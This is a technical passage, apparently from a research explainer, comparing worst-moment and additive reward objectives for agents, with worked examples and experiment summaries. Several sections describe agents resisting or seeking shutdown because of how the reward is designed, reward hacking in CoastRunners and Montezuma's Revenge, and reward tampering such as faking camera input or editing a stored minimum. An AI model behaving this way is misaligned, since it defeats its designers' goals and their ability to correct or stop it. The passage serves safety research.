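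If rewards are whole numbers and every history has the same length, leximin ranks histories the same way as a sum of transformed rewards. For a day of four hours, the designer can replace each reward r with −5^(−r). One hour worth 3 then adds −1/125 to the total, which is lower than the combined −4/625 from four hours worth 4, so the milder hours in a day can never outweigh a worse one. The same formula works for longer days if the designer replaces the 5 with a number larger than the number of hours.

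Leximin therefore brings back some of the additive agent's incentives. The agent that had already consumed 3 needed wealth of only about 63 to keep consuming 3 for 100 steps, but under leximin it could use more wealth to improve all the remaining steps. The transformed sum also makes the robot much more cautious about risk. Suppose it can choose between a certain day of 4s and a day of 9s in which one hour might be worth 1 instead. An agent that maximises the expected minimum takes the risk if the probability of the bad hour is below 62.5%, but one that maximises the expected transformed sum takes it only below about 3%. A designer can avoid this extra caution by ranking policies on their expected minimum and using the second-worst hour only to break ties.

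Shutdown also creates a problem for leximin, because the histories being compared can then differ in length. If the designer scores each missing hour as 0, the robot has a reason to resist shutdown, and if the designer scores each as 10, the robot has a reason to seek shutdown.

Breaking ties by *total reward* gives the robot useful work to do after an accident. It picks plan C when h is 5 and plan D when h is 3. But it now acts as an additive agent whenever its reward stays above the running minimum, so if rewards are positive it resists shutdown whenever it can stay on safely. A lower running minimum leaves it freer to pursue total reward. It won't cause an accident to get this freedom, because that would lower its minimum.

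*Random choice* adds no new goal, but it is unreliable. When h is 1, the robot picks plan E one time in five. The odds also depend on how the designer counts plans. If the designer counted ten versions of E that differ only in which way the robot faces, the chance of picking E would rise to ten in fourteen. As Turner and Tadepalli showed for satisficers, random choice can also make staying in operation more likely because more of the acceptable options require it.

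The robot could also pick the plan that makes the *least change* to its surroundings. This removes most reasons to gather resources after an accident, but also the reason to work. With h at 3, the robot would sit still as long as the house never fell below 3. If the measure includes changes that other people make, the robot also has a reason to stop its owner from moving the furniture.

### Aiming for a target

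Instead of relying on a tie-breaker, a designer could make the agent aim for a range, so that doing too well also counts as missing the target. *Agents that don’t become maximisers* gives an example with three actions worth 0, 5 and 10. Chance removes one, and the agent chooses between the other two. It wants its expected utility, calculated before the removal, to be between 4 and 6. It can get exactly 5 by choosing 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. These preferences are circular, but no consistent ranking of the three actions works, because each gives an average of at most 3.3 or at least 6.7.

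An agent like this can't simply maximise, but it can mix an extreme plan with a useless one. If it wants an expected utility between 0.8 and 1, a plan with a 90% chance of 1 and a 10% chance of 0 is acceptable, however extreme the plan is. The agent may also have a reason to avoid information. In the discussion of the post, Armstrong describes an agent that wants to stay unsure about some question, so it benefits from not watching a video that would settle it.

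The aspiration-based agents mentioned earlier, which aim for a set expected total, face the same difficulty. The crudest way to hit the target is to choose randomly, with weighted odds, between the policy with the highest expected total and the one with the lowest. An agent asked to restore the Earth's average temperature could then choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

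Their designers propose a more moderate method. The agent first works out the highest and lowest expected totals it can reach from each state. It then picks two actions, one that suits a target at or above its own and one that suits a target at or below it, and randomises between them so that its expected total matches its target. After each action, it sets a target for the next state at the same relative position between that state's lowest and highest totals. For example, an agent that wants 2.5 apples on average, and can buy three or six at a market, could go and buy three with probability 5/6 and otherwise stay at home. Safety rules can guide which two actions the agent picks.

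The target could also be an expected minimum. A robot that aimed for 4 would have no reason to raise its worst hour to 9. But it could reach 4 with either a steady day of 4s or the earlier gamble between a day that never falls below 9 and one that falls to 1. The designer would still have to limit how much the results could vary.

*Homeostatic* goals put the target on the quantity itself instead of its expected value. Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2025), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, take the idea from biology, where an animal needs enough food and water but too much of either does harm. They argue that bounded goals of this kind lower the stakes and so weaken the incentive for extreme actions. A simple version gives the agent a reward of

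−w₁·(target₁ − actual₁)² − w₂·(target₂ − actual₂)² − …

where the weights w set the importance of each need. The agent still maximises, but there is little left to gain near the target. Reducing an error from 0.1 to 0.01 improves the reward by less than a hundredth of what it gains by removing an error of 1.

A homeostatic goal works better with a sum over time than with a minimum. Suppose a thermostat is meant to keep a room at 20°C and has once let it reach 26°C. If only the worst moment counts, every temperature from 14°C to 26°C is now equally good. With a sum of errors, any further deviation from 20°C still lowers the score.

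### A soft minimum over several objectives

An agent with several needs also has to decide how to combine them. One suggestion in the discussion of Armstrong's first post is to merge the targets N₁ and N₂ for two utilities, U₁ and U₂, by requiring the expected value of min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂) to be above 0. This is stricter than meeting each target on average. If both targets are 4 and a coin toss gives utilities of either (10, 0) or (0, 10), each utility meets its target with an expected value of 5, but the combined requirement fails because the smaller difference is always −4.

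*Soft maximin* is a milder way to prioritise the lowest-scoring objective. It applies a curve to each objective's value x and adds the results. The curve can be, for example, ln(x + 1) when x is positive and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise, which makes losses count for much more than gains. Suppose the robot can score 3 for cleaning and −2 for safety, or 0.5 for cleaning and 0 for safety. The first option has the higher plain sum (1 against 0.5), but the second scores higher with the curve (about 0.4 against −5.0).

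Grid-world experiments compared a soft-maximin agent, which uses this curve, with an agent that put a safety threshold ahead of its main task. The soft-maximin agent made fewer serious mistakes while learning to carry breakable bottles, but did worse at a box-pushing puzzle. By the end of training, the two performed equally well in three of the four environments.

A further experiment offered agents food, drink and gold. When gold was worth 16 times its original value, the soft-maximin agent spent about 258 of its last 5,000 steps collecting it and ended up with slightly less food and drink than an agent whose curve levelled off for gains, which spent 40 steps on gold. In a simpler version without gold, an agent that just added up its objectives settled on a single resource.

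These agents add up rewards over time within each objective, then take the soft minimum over objectives rather than over moments. Later meals can therefore make up for a missed one, which they could not do for a worst-moment agent.

### Can language models hold a target?

Language models did poorly on homeostatic tasks in a few experiments, though the models were old. Pihlakas and Pyykkö placed GPT-4o-mini in a small simulated room with food. When more food was always better, it averaged 19.95 points per step, as good as hand-written rules. When eating too much or too little was penalized, it averaged −92.75, slightly worse than random moves, while the hand-written rules scored 8.20. Agents trained by three standard reinforcement-learning methods also did about as badly as random moves. The language model had only one trial per task, so its exact scores are unreliable.

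Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, removed the room and gave the models only numbers. They ran GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku ten times each on several tasks of 100 steps. Both models could usually keep one quantity near its target. With two independent quantities, they often began well and then drove one of them far too high. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept raising its consumption until it took 325 units in a single step, when the level was already about 11,000 above a target of 100. It earned 325 points for consuming and lost about 110,000 for the excess.

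The model was losing points by any measure that counted the penalty, even though its behaviour looks like runaway maximisation. It may have been continuing the pattern of its own recent answers, one of the explanations Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest. They give examples of failures but no overall failure rates. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, describes a related task with two goals that had diminishing returns, where an explicit hint to balance the goals helped a lot but didn't prevent every failure.

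Scoring these runs by their worst moment would have penalised the runaway consumption, because nearly every step scored lower than any before it. It would have done less to correct a run in which the level climbed to 232 above the target and then stopped rising. The ordinary penalties gave the model a reason to stop consuming and let the level drift back down, but worst-moment scoring would have given it no reason to do so as long as things didn't get worse.

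*SimulCost* (2026) found a more ordinary failure to satisfice when language models chose the settings for physics simulations. Some models reached an adequate result early but kept searching for the best one, even though they had been told that every attempt added to the cost. Models also made the opposite mistake, accepting the first result that converged and ignoring signs that something was physically wrong.

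## What happens when the reward is measured or specified wrongly?

When the reward doesn't correctly measure what the designer wants, the two objectives tend to fail in different ways. An agent scored by its total reward can collect a mistakenly high reward over and over. If the agent is scored by its worst moment, a single reading that is too low can cap its score for the rest of the task.

Suppose the true rewards for a day are (6, 6, 6, 6). If a fault records one 6 as 106, the sum rises from 24 to 124, but the minimum stays at 6. If a fault records one 6 as 0, the sum falls only to 18, but the minimum falls to 0. A false high reading changes the minimum only when it hides the day's lowest reward. For example, if (6, 6, 1, 6) is recorded as (6, 6, 9, 6), the minimum rises from 1 to 6.

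If each reward is wrong by at most e, then the lowest reward and the average reward are also wrong by at most e. Under either objective, the policy that looks best is at most 2e worse than the policy that really is best, so using the minimum gives no special protection against small errors in every state. The objectives differ more when errors are large, when the agent can revisit the states where they occur, or when they are random.

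### Collecting the same reward again and again

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Their agent instead circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20% more on average than human players.

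A worst-moment agent would have no reason to circle or to race, because most moments bring no points and the lowest reward is 0 whatever the boat does. But if each reward covered a longer period, such as a minute, and circling in the lagoon earned more points in its worst minute than racing the course did, a worst-moment agent would circle too.

A much smaller error can do as much damage. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study what happens when a reward function treats a means slightly as if it were an end. Their example has three states:

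- The *common state* has a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and then reaches the means.
- The *means* has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the end.
- The *end* has a large reward, M. The agent can't stay there, and its next step takes it back to the common state.

An agent that always tries to move on gets an average reward of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). If M is 100 and ε is 0.01, this is about 0.97 per step, the best possible. Suppose the designer gives the means a reward of 1 instead of −1, because reaching it is a sign of progress. This is an error of only 2 points on a scale that runs from −1 to 100. Under the mistaken reward, staying at the means earns 1 per step, while going round earns only 0.99. The agent stays at the means for ever, and its true average reward is −1, the worst possible.

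Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result about mistaken rewards of the form

(1 − β)·r + β·V

where r is the true reward and V measures how much reward a state promises under the best policy, relative to the long-run average. However small β is, as long as it is above 0, the agent ends up at the means if M is large enough and ε small enough. With the numbers above, a β of slightly more than 2% is enough. The theorem covers only this environment, but they expect similar trouble wherever the agent can rarely revisit the most rewarding states and can easily linger in poor states that lead to them.

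This kind of error can easily arise when a system learns its reward from people's choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike the taste of vegetables but care about their health. A common learning method assumes that choices between short clips of behaviour reflect only the rewards within the clips. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the clips are single steps and people also consider what each clip leads to, the method learns V instead of r. They also point to an agent that played the game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward. It climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.

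The same mistake could make an agent avoid shutdown. If its owner wants it to shut down and the learned reward gives credit for steps towards shutdown, the agent may keep running to collect more of that credit.

### A worst-moment agent in the same three states

With M at 100 and ε at 0.01, a worst-moment agent's behaviour depends on where it starts.

| Agent | Correct reward (means = −1) | Mistaken reward (means = 1) |
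| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximises average reward | keeps moving, true average 0.97 | stays at the means, true average −1 |
| Worst-moment, starts in the common state | stays there, true average 0 | indifferent between all policies |
| Worst-moment, starts at the means | indifferent between all policies | stays at the means, true average −1 |

When the reward is correct, a worst-moment agent that starts in the common state stays there to avoid the −1 on the way to the end, so it never earns the 100. When the reward is mistaken, the agent's first reward of 0 is already the lowest available, so it has no reason to seek out the means or to avoid settling there.

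An agent that starts at the means has a definite reason to stay there once the reward is mistaken. Moving on would earn 100 at the next step, but then 0 in the common state. Scoring by the minimum therefore removes the agent's incentive to seek this mistaken reward, but not its incentive to keep it.

It would be better to correct the reward itself. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a method that assumes people's choices depend on both the rewards within a clip and the value of its final state, and learns the two separately. This would help an agent with either objective.

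### Noise makes the minimum too low

Real sensors also make random errors. Suppose each reading equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the true reward never changes, the lowest reading falls further below it as the number of readings grows, while the average reading gets more accurate.

| Number of readings | Expected gap between the true reward and the lowest reading | Standard deviation of the average reading |
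| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.5σ | 0.32σ |
| 100 | 2.5σ | 0.10σ |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ | 0.03σ |

This noise doesn't change any policy's expected total, so an additive agent that maximises expected reward chooses as it would with perfect sensors. But the noise lowers the expected minimum, and lowers it most where the sensors are worst.

A worst-moment robot may therefore choose a state with a less noisy sensor over one with a higher true reward. Suppose an hour in the kitchen is worth 6 and the sensor there has a σ of 1, while an hour in the study is worth 5 and the sensor there has a σ of 0.2. Over 100 hours, the expected lowest reading is about 3.5 in the kitchen and 4.5 in the study, so the robot works in the study, as it would for any job of six hours or more. An additive robot works in the kitchen, where it expects a total of 600 instead of 500.

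The designer can reduce the problem by averaging several readings of each hour before finding the minimum. With 25 independent readings an hour, the gap over 100 hours shrinks from 2.5σ to 0.5σ. Averaging across different hours would be a mistake, because it would also hide real disasters.

Occasional faults need a different remedy. If a sensor has a 1% chance each hour of reading 0 by mistake, the chance of at least one false 0 in 100 hours is 63%. Using the middle reading from three independent sensors lowers that chance to about 3%. Neither remedy helps if all the sensors share a fault, such as steam on every lens.

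### When tampering pays

A capable agent may be able to tamper with how its reward is measured instead of changing its surroundings. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways to do this. The agent can alter the program that computes its reward or give that program false information. For example, a robot could mislead the program by holding a photograph of a clean kitchen in front of its camera. By the paper's definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper if it can tamper and doing so would increase the reward it observes.

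Suppose honest work would earn the robot 6 an hour for the next 100 hours, and tampering would make every reading a 10. An additive robot gains 400 by tampering. A worst-moment robot gains 2 if its lowest reward so far is 8, and nothing if it is 6 or less. A maximiser would tamper even for a gain of 2 if tampering had no downside. But suppose the robot must first spend one of the 100 hours on the tampering, for a reward of 3. The additive robot still gains 393. The worst-moment robot whose lowest reward so far is 8 would lower its score from 6 to 3, so it leaves the sensor alone.

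Noise gives the worst-moment robot an extra reason to tamper with its sensor. In the noisy kitchen, it expects a lowest reading of about 3.5, so it would gain about 2.5 by freezing the sensor at the true value of 6. The additive robot would gain nothing by freezing the sensor, because its expected total is 600 either way. A frozen sensor would also miss a real fire.

An agent may also tamper with the stored running minimum. If its score is the number in memory at the end of the day, it has a reason to raise that number. Under the step-by-step rewards described earlier, it has a reason to lower it. Suppose the stored number is 9 and the next hour will be worth 4, for a reward of min(0, 4 − 9) = −5. If the agent first changes the stored number to 0, the reward is min(0, 4 − 0) = 0, and the rewards so far add up to 9 instead of 4.

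Everitt and colleagues discuss designs that remove these incentives. In one, the agent judges every plan by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by installing one that gives higher rewards. They show that tampering in these designs has no causal path to the quantity the agent maximises. They assume this quantity is a sum of rewards, but the same reasoning should apply to the minimum of those rewards, as long as the design also protects the stored number.

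*Quantilising* offers some protection when the false high readings already exist. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent that picks at random among states whose observed reward is above a threshold, rather than choosing the highest. Suppose 100 states have readings of at least 8, but five of those readings are false and the true reward in those states is 0. A random pick has an expected true reward of at least 7.6, whereas the state with the highest reading could easily be one of the five. For an agent scored by its worst moment, the protection depends on how often it picks. If it picks once and stays, its expected true minimum is also at least 7.6. If it picks again every hour for 100 hours, it has less than a 1% chance of avoiding all five bad states.

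### The worst case over possible goals

Several proposals deal with a wrong reward by taking the worst case over many possible goals instead of over moments.

This approach could have helped with the boat race. Suppose the designer is unsure whether the goal is to hit targets or to finish, and an ordinary completed race scores 100 on both. Circling in the lagoon scores 120 for targets but 0 for finishing. The boat completes the race because its worst score is then 100 rather than 0. This works only because the designer included finishing as a possible goal.

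The reduced-impact proposal mentioned earlier assigns shutting down a utility of 0 under every candidate goal. The agent then takes an action only if its expected utility is at least 0 under all of them. If the candidates include a goal and its exact opposite, the agent may have no option except to shut down.

Such an agent can still learn which goal is right. Suppose one plan is worth 5 under the first goal and 0 under the second, another is worth 0 under the first and 5 under the second, and a compromise is worth 3 under both. Without further information, the agent picks the compromise. If it can first make an observation that identifies the right goal 75% of the time, following that observation is worth 3.75 whichever goal is right, so the agent does that. But this approach doesn't account for a goal that is missing from the list, and it makes shutdown less reliable if the designer also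 gives the agent a main task. If the agent has already harmed one candidate goal, it may try to repair the harm before it obeys an order to stop.

An *infrafunction* extends the idea from a short list to a set of utility functions. The agent scores each way of randomising its actions by the lowest expected utility it has under any function in the set. Randomising can then be strictly better than any single action, which never happens with one utility function. If action A is worth 10 under one function and 0 under another, and action B is worth 0 under the first and 10 under the second, each action scores 0, but a fair coin toss between them scores 5.

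Quantilising is the best policy for one such set, which contains every utility function whose average distance from the stated one, over a range of familiar actions, is at most some small amount. Suppose there are 100 equally familiar actions and the average error is at most 0.05, so the errors add up to at most 5. The best-looking action, with a stated utility of 10, could really be worth 5. A random choice among the ten best, with an average stated utility of 9, is worth at least 8.5 on average, because the errors for those ten add up to at most 5. This guarantee covers rare but large errors, but not a mistake that affects most familiar actions, and it doesn't apply to unfamiliar ones.

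An agent with an infrafunction also needs a kind of memory. To keep to its original plan, it must consider how well each possible goal would have done if events had gone differently, much as a worst-moment agent must remember its running minimum.

A designer has to limit the set of possible true rewards, because an agent that prepared for every conceivable goal could do nothing useful. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) limits it to those that have a specified correlation with the designer's reward, and trains the agent against the worst of them. In five test environments, this gave better worst-case rewards than ORPO, an earlier method. The worst-case guarantee fails if the designer overestimates how closely their reward correlates with the true one.

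In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) criticise a related use of the worst case, as a measure of how badly an agent has done. A knowledgeable and malicious agent would achieve the lowest value any policy could produce, but the usual worry is an agent that does harm as a by-product of pursuing the wrong goal. They start instead from a *baseline value*, the value of what would happen with no agent. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below this baseline without causing a catastrophe, so they add a second reference point, the value of a history that has nothing to do with what people want. The nearer an agent's results come to that second value, the more catastrophic they are.

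### The worst case over environments

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Suppose a mouse in a maze gets a reward for reaching cheese, and the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. The mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese, a failure called *goal misgeneralisation*.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why ordinary training can miss this. If no maze is worth more than 1, and the two goals require different behaviour in only 1% of mazes, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training may well stop that close to the best score. They propose minimising the highest *regret* instead, which is the gap between the best possible score in a maze and the agent's score. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in the mazes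 where the goals differ, however rare those mazes are. They prove that if an agent's highest expected regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average score is within ε of the best for any mixture of the available mazes.

A simple worst case over scores wouldn't work, because some mazes are impossible.

| Maze | Best possible score | Mouse that goes to the corner | Mouse that goes to the cheese |
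| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese out of reach | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lowest score | | 0 | 0 |
| Highest regret | | 1 | 0 |

The two mice tie on their lowest score because neither can solve the impossible maze. Policies tie in the same way when an agent is scored by its worst moment and a bad hour is unavoidable. Regret doesn't count losses that no policy could have prevented.

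Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three kinds of simulated maze. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, so the mouse could learn to look for the dish instead. In the third, the mouse needed keys to open chests, and it could learn to collect more keys than it needed. Between 0.001% and 10% of the training mazes separated the right goal from the wrong one, and the researchers also tried 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested each agent on 256 mazes that separated the two goals.

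With randomly drawn training mazes, agents needed a share of about 10% to learn the right goal in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. Regret-based methods, which store mazes with high estimated regret and train on them repeatedly, all succeeded at 1% in the corner task. The most advanced one, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of stored mazes. Given the exact best score for each maze, it performed well in all three tasks at every share above zero. In the dish task, most regret-based methods did more to prevent the failure in 200 million training steps than ordinary training did in 1.5 billion.

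The best possible score is rarely known exactly outside a simulation. When ACCEL estimated it from the highest score so far, it did worse in the key task than ordinary training, probably because agents seldom reached a high score there by chance. The researchers also tried training on the mazes with the lowest scores instead of the highest regret. When they did this in the corner task, about 80% of the stored mazes were impossible in most runs, and the agents did badly even in ordinary mazes.

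Estimating regret remains difficult. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) warns that a poor estimate can make training concentrate on tasks where the agent did badly only by chance, the same problem that noise causes when scoring by a minimum. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) reports a new estimate that beats two common ones in similar mazes. According to *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024), even with perfect estimates, an agent that has reached the lowest possible worst-case regret may stop improving in other environments where it could still do better.

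Minimax regret also depends on a correct reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward reliably favours the true goal in the rare mazes, and acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such cases. If the reward for the boat race counts only the targets hit, circling in the lagoon has low regret and finishing the race has high regret. Training to reduce regret would then teach the boat to circle more reliably.

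## Can a worst-moment rule and a sum be combined, and what have experiments found?

A designer can combine the two rules, usually by training the agent to maximize its total reward while staying within a limit at every moment. In simulated control tasks, recent agents trained this way earn high rewards and rarely break the limit. But someone has to specify the limit first, which is unusually easy in these tasks.

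### Why a minimum alone leaves work undone

Suppose the robot's reward measures only safety, such as its distance from the nearest thing it could damage. Hsu and colleagues point out that a robot can typically stay safe by staying still indefinitely. With this reward, the robot would have no reason to leave its dock, whether it was scored by its worst moment or by its total reward.

Adding points for housework gets the additive robot to do it, but has much less effect on the worst-moment robot. The robot has to recharge, and if an hour on the dock is worth 4, no day can score above 4. Once every other hour is worth at least 4, a spotless house and a barely tolerable one get the same score. A tie-breaking rule helps only when the worst moments are exactly equal. A plan that raised the worst hour from 4 to 4.01 would still beat one that raised every other hour from 4 to 9.

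An early experiment shows a mild form of this problem. In the video game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. Cui and Yu gave their worst-moment agent a reward of −1 for missing the ball and 0 otherwise, while an additive agent got the usual points for bricks. The worst-moment agent learned slightly more slowly and scored lower. Cui and Yu think this is probably because it aimed only to keep the ball in play, so it didn't learn which shots destroy the most bricks.

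The two agents learned at a similar pace in their other classic task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. The worst-moment agent got −1 when the pole tilted more than 12 degrees, discounted so that a later fall counted for less. This is weak evidence about the minimum because the sum of these rewards would have equalled their minimum, as with the car whose drive ends at its first crash.

The minimum did better in routing, where the slowest link determines a route's rate. On a small network, Cui and Yu's worst-moment agent found the best route, with a rate of 5, while the additive agent took an extra link and got a rate of 4. The additive agent was a weak baseline, though, because adding up link rates rewards longer routes.

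The minimum can be hard to learn from even when it is the right goal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Routing for Heterogeneous Multi-Hop Wireless Networks* (2025) reports that an agent rewarded with the bottleneck rate couldn't learn, because the early links could determine the rate and make later choices irrelevant. The remedy was to credit every choice along the route with the final rate once the route was complete.

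### Adding the minimum to the sum

The simplest combination is a weighted mix:

(1 − w) · (average reward) + w · (lowest reward)

where w is between 0 and 1. The robot's rushed day of (9, 9, 9, 1) has an average of 7 and a minimum of 1, so it scores 7 − 6w. The slow day of (4, 4, 4, 4) scores 4 whatever w is. The robot therefore prefers the slow day when w is above ½. After an accident, the average still gives it a reason to work well.

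But good hours can now make up for a bad one, which the minimum was supposed to prevent. If the designer uses the total instead of the average, the balance between the two rules also depends on the length of the task. Suppose the score is the total plus c times the lowest reward. On the four-hour day, the slow plan wins when c is above 4. On a 100-hour job with one bad hour, c has to be above 164 for the slow plan to win.

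*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* tests a combination of this kind on a simulated lunar lander in random wind. The agent's score is its usual total reward minus c times its top speed, since a spacecraft that goes too fast can overheat. A comparison agent instead loses c times the square of its speed at every step. The researchers trained five agents of each kind at several values of c, and the agents penalized for top speed consistently got a better trade-off between ordinary reward and top speed. This is expected because the test measured top speed and only these agents had trained on it directly. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can learn from a sum and a worst moment together, even when chance affects the result.

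### A limit on average cost and a limit at every moment

A designer who doesn't want reward to make up for harm can keep the two in separate accounts. A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, gives each moment a cost c as well as a reward r. The agent maximises

E[ r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … ]  subject to  E[ c₁ + γ·c₂ + γ²·c₃ + … ] ≤ d

where d is its cost budget. The usual way to solve this is to charge the agent a price, λ, for each unit of cost. The training program raises the price when the agent is over budget and lowers it when the agent is under.

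Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such methods limit only the expected total cost. An average can hide a rare disaster. Suppose the robot has a 100-hour job, and its owner wants no hour to be worth less than 4. The cost of an hour is its shortfall below 4, and the budget for the whole job is 1, with no discounting. The robot can choose among three plans:

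- The *steady* plan earns 5 every hour.
- The *careless* plan earns 9 in 90 of the hours and 3.9 in the other ten.
- The *reckless* plan earns 9 every hour, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance that one hour is a disaster worth −996.

| Plan | Expected total reward | Expected total cost | Expected minimum | Within the budget? | Never below 4? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | 500 | 0 | 5 | yes | yes |
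| Careless | 849 | 1 | 3.9 | yes | no |
| Reckless | 899 | 1 | 8.0 | yes | no |

A robot with the cost budget picks the reckless plan, because a small chance of a catastrophe uses as much of the budget as ten trivial lapses. It also picks the reckless plan if it maximises the expected minimum, which averages over luck too. Only a limit that must hold at every moment, whatever the robot's luck, leaves just the steady plan, and this lowers the expected reward by 399 points.

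The two kinds of limit are equivalent when the budget is 0. Costs are never negative, so their average can be 0 only if the chance of a breach is 0. A designer could also assign a cost of 1 to the first breach, whatever its size, and 0 to later ones. Without discounting, the expected cost is then the probability of at least one breach, and a budget of 0.0005 would exclude the reckless plan.

If every plan carries some risk, a strict limit is useless because it rules out every plan. When the robot can meet the limit, it still tries to maximize its total reward within that limit, so it has the usual reasons to stay switched on and gather resources. The limit removes those reasons only if it covers the actions the robot would take to stay on or gather resources.

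### Reaching a target without failing

Some jobs have an end point, such as delivering a tray to the lounge. A *reach-avoid* objective asks the agent to get there without failing on the way. Let ℓ(s) be positive when the robot is at its target, and let the *safety margin*, g(s), be positive when it is safe. A history's score is

max over t of min{ ℓ(s_t), g(s₁), g(s₂), …, g(s_t) }

The robot is scored on its best moment of arrival, capped by the lowest safety margin up to that moment. Suppose over three steps ℓ is −2, −1 and 4, and the safety margin g is 3, 2 and 5. The robot arrives at the third step, and its score is min(4, 3, 2, 5) = 2. A positive score means the robot arrived safely.

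To find the states from which a robot can reach its goal without failing first, a designer has to solve for reaching and avoiding together. If the toddler is asleep in the only doorway, the robot may be able to reach the lounge or avoid the toddler, but not both. Conversely, a robot that is bound to fail eventually may still be able to deliver the tray first.

In 2021, Hsu and colleagues compared reach-avoid learning with learning from an ordinary sum of rewards. Their agent steered a point that drifted steadily upwards past three obstacles towards a box. The additive agent earned 1 for reaching the box and received a penalty for a collision. With a penalty of 1, it did fairly well, though its paths often passed close to the obstacles. With a penalty of 0.1, it learned much more slowly than the reach-avoid agent. The reach-avoid agent had the highest final success rate and needed no penalty.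 When the researchers replaced the three obstacles with two thin ones, the additive agents failed over much of the area, even when hitting an obstacle ended the attempt.

The reach-avoid agents were less accurate at predicting whether they would succeed. Hsu and colleagues measured how often a network predicted success and its policy then failed. This false-success rate was 6.6% and 7.9% for two simulated cars, 20% for a lunar lander and 23.3% for a game in which one car chased another. For the two single cars, running each plan in an accurate simulator before carrying it out reduced the rate to 0.

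A reach-avoid score also ignores everything after arrival. If the robot delivers the tray and the safety margin then drops to −1, its score is still 2. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Objective reinforcement learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, correct this with the score

min{ highest ℓ in the history, lowest g in the history }

which would be min(4, −1) = −1. They call the task *reach-always-avoid*. They also study a *reach-reach* task with two targets, where the score is the lower of the agent's best results on each.

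Both tasks require memory. A robot beside a traffic cone should knock it over if that is the only way to reach its target, but not if it has already reached the target. For reach-always-avoid, Sharpless and colleagues have the agent remember its best ℓ and lowest g so far, and they prove that no further memory helps when nothing is random. They also break the task into two familiar ones. The agent first computes V(s), the highest minimum margin it can secure from state s onwards. It then solves an ordinary reach-avoid problem with min{ ℓ(s), V(s) } in place of ℓ(s), so that a target counts only if the agent can stay safe after reaching it.

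The experiments used a simulated hopping robot, a fighter jet, a two-legged runner and a navigation task, with 1,000 attempts for each agent. The method came first or second in every task against ten other methods. Nearly all the methods could often meet one of the two objectives, but few met both as the tasks got harder.

When the researchers added random noise to the runner's movements, their method's best success rate on reach-always-avoid was 8 to 22 percentage points above the next best method's, until the noise was so strong that every method did badly. These figures come from the best of only three training runs. The method also averages over chance in the wrong order, as the stepwise minimum does, and Sharpless and colleagues say it has no guarantee in random environments.

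*Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) defines a task with a deadline. The agent must either reach a target by the deadline or be in a chosen set of states when the deadline comes, and it must stay within its limits until it does one or the other. For example, a robot could be told to deliver lunch by noon or be back on its dock at noon. Five older kinds of task, including plain avoidance and reach-avoid, are special cases of this one, and the same differential equation covers them all.

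Reach-avoid goals give an agent a reason to finish a job, but not to keep doing useful work. The designer needs a sum of rewards, subject to a limit, to encourage continued work.

### Learning the work and the limit together

Engineers often build such an agent in two parts. One part learns the task without regard to safety, and a *safety filter* intervenes whenever the next action would be unsafe. Rao and colleagues note that the machine then moves in jerks, because the first part keeps heading for the boundary and the filter keeps pulling it back.

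They instead train one policy with two linked values. The *safety value*, S(s, a), estimates the lowest safety margin the agent will meet if it takes action a and then follows its current policy. It comes from Fisac and colleagues' discounted safety recursion. The *joint value*, Q(s, a), combines this with reward. Without an opponent, it is

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ)·min{ r, K·g(s) } + γ·min{ r + E[V(s′)], K·S(s, a) }

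where r is the reward for this step, V(s′) is the highest joint value available in the next state, and K is a number that puts safety margins on the same scale as total reward. The agent takes the action with the highest joint value. In the full version an opponent also disturbs the agent after seeing its action, and both values assume the worst disturbance.

When K·S is large, neither minimum has any effect, and the equation becomes the ordinary Q = r + γ·E[V(s′)]. When the agent is heading for a failure, S is negative and keeps Q low no matter how much reward lies ahead.

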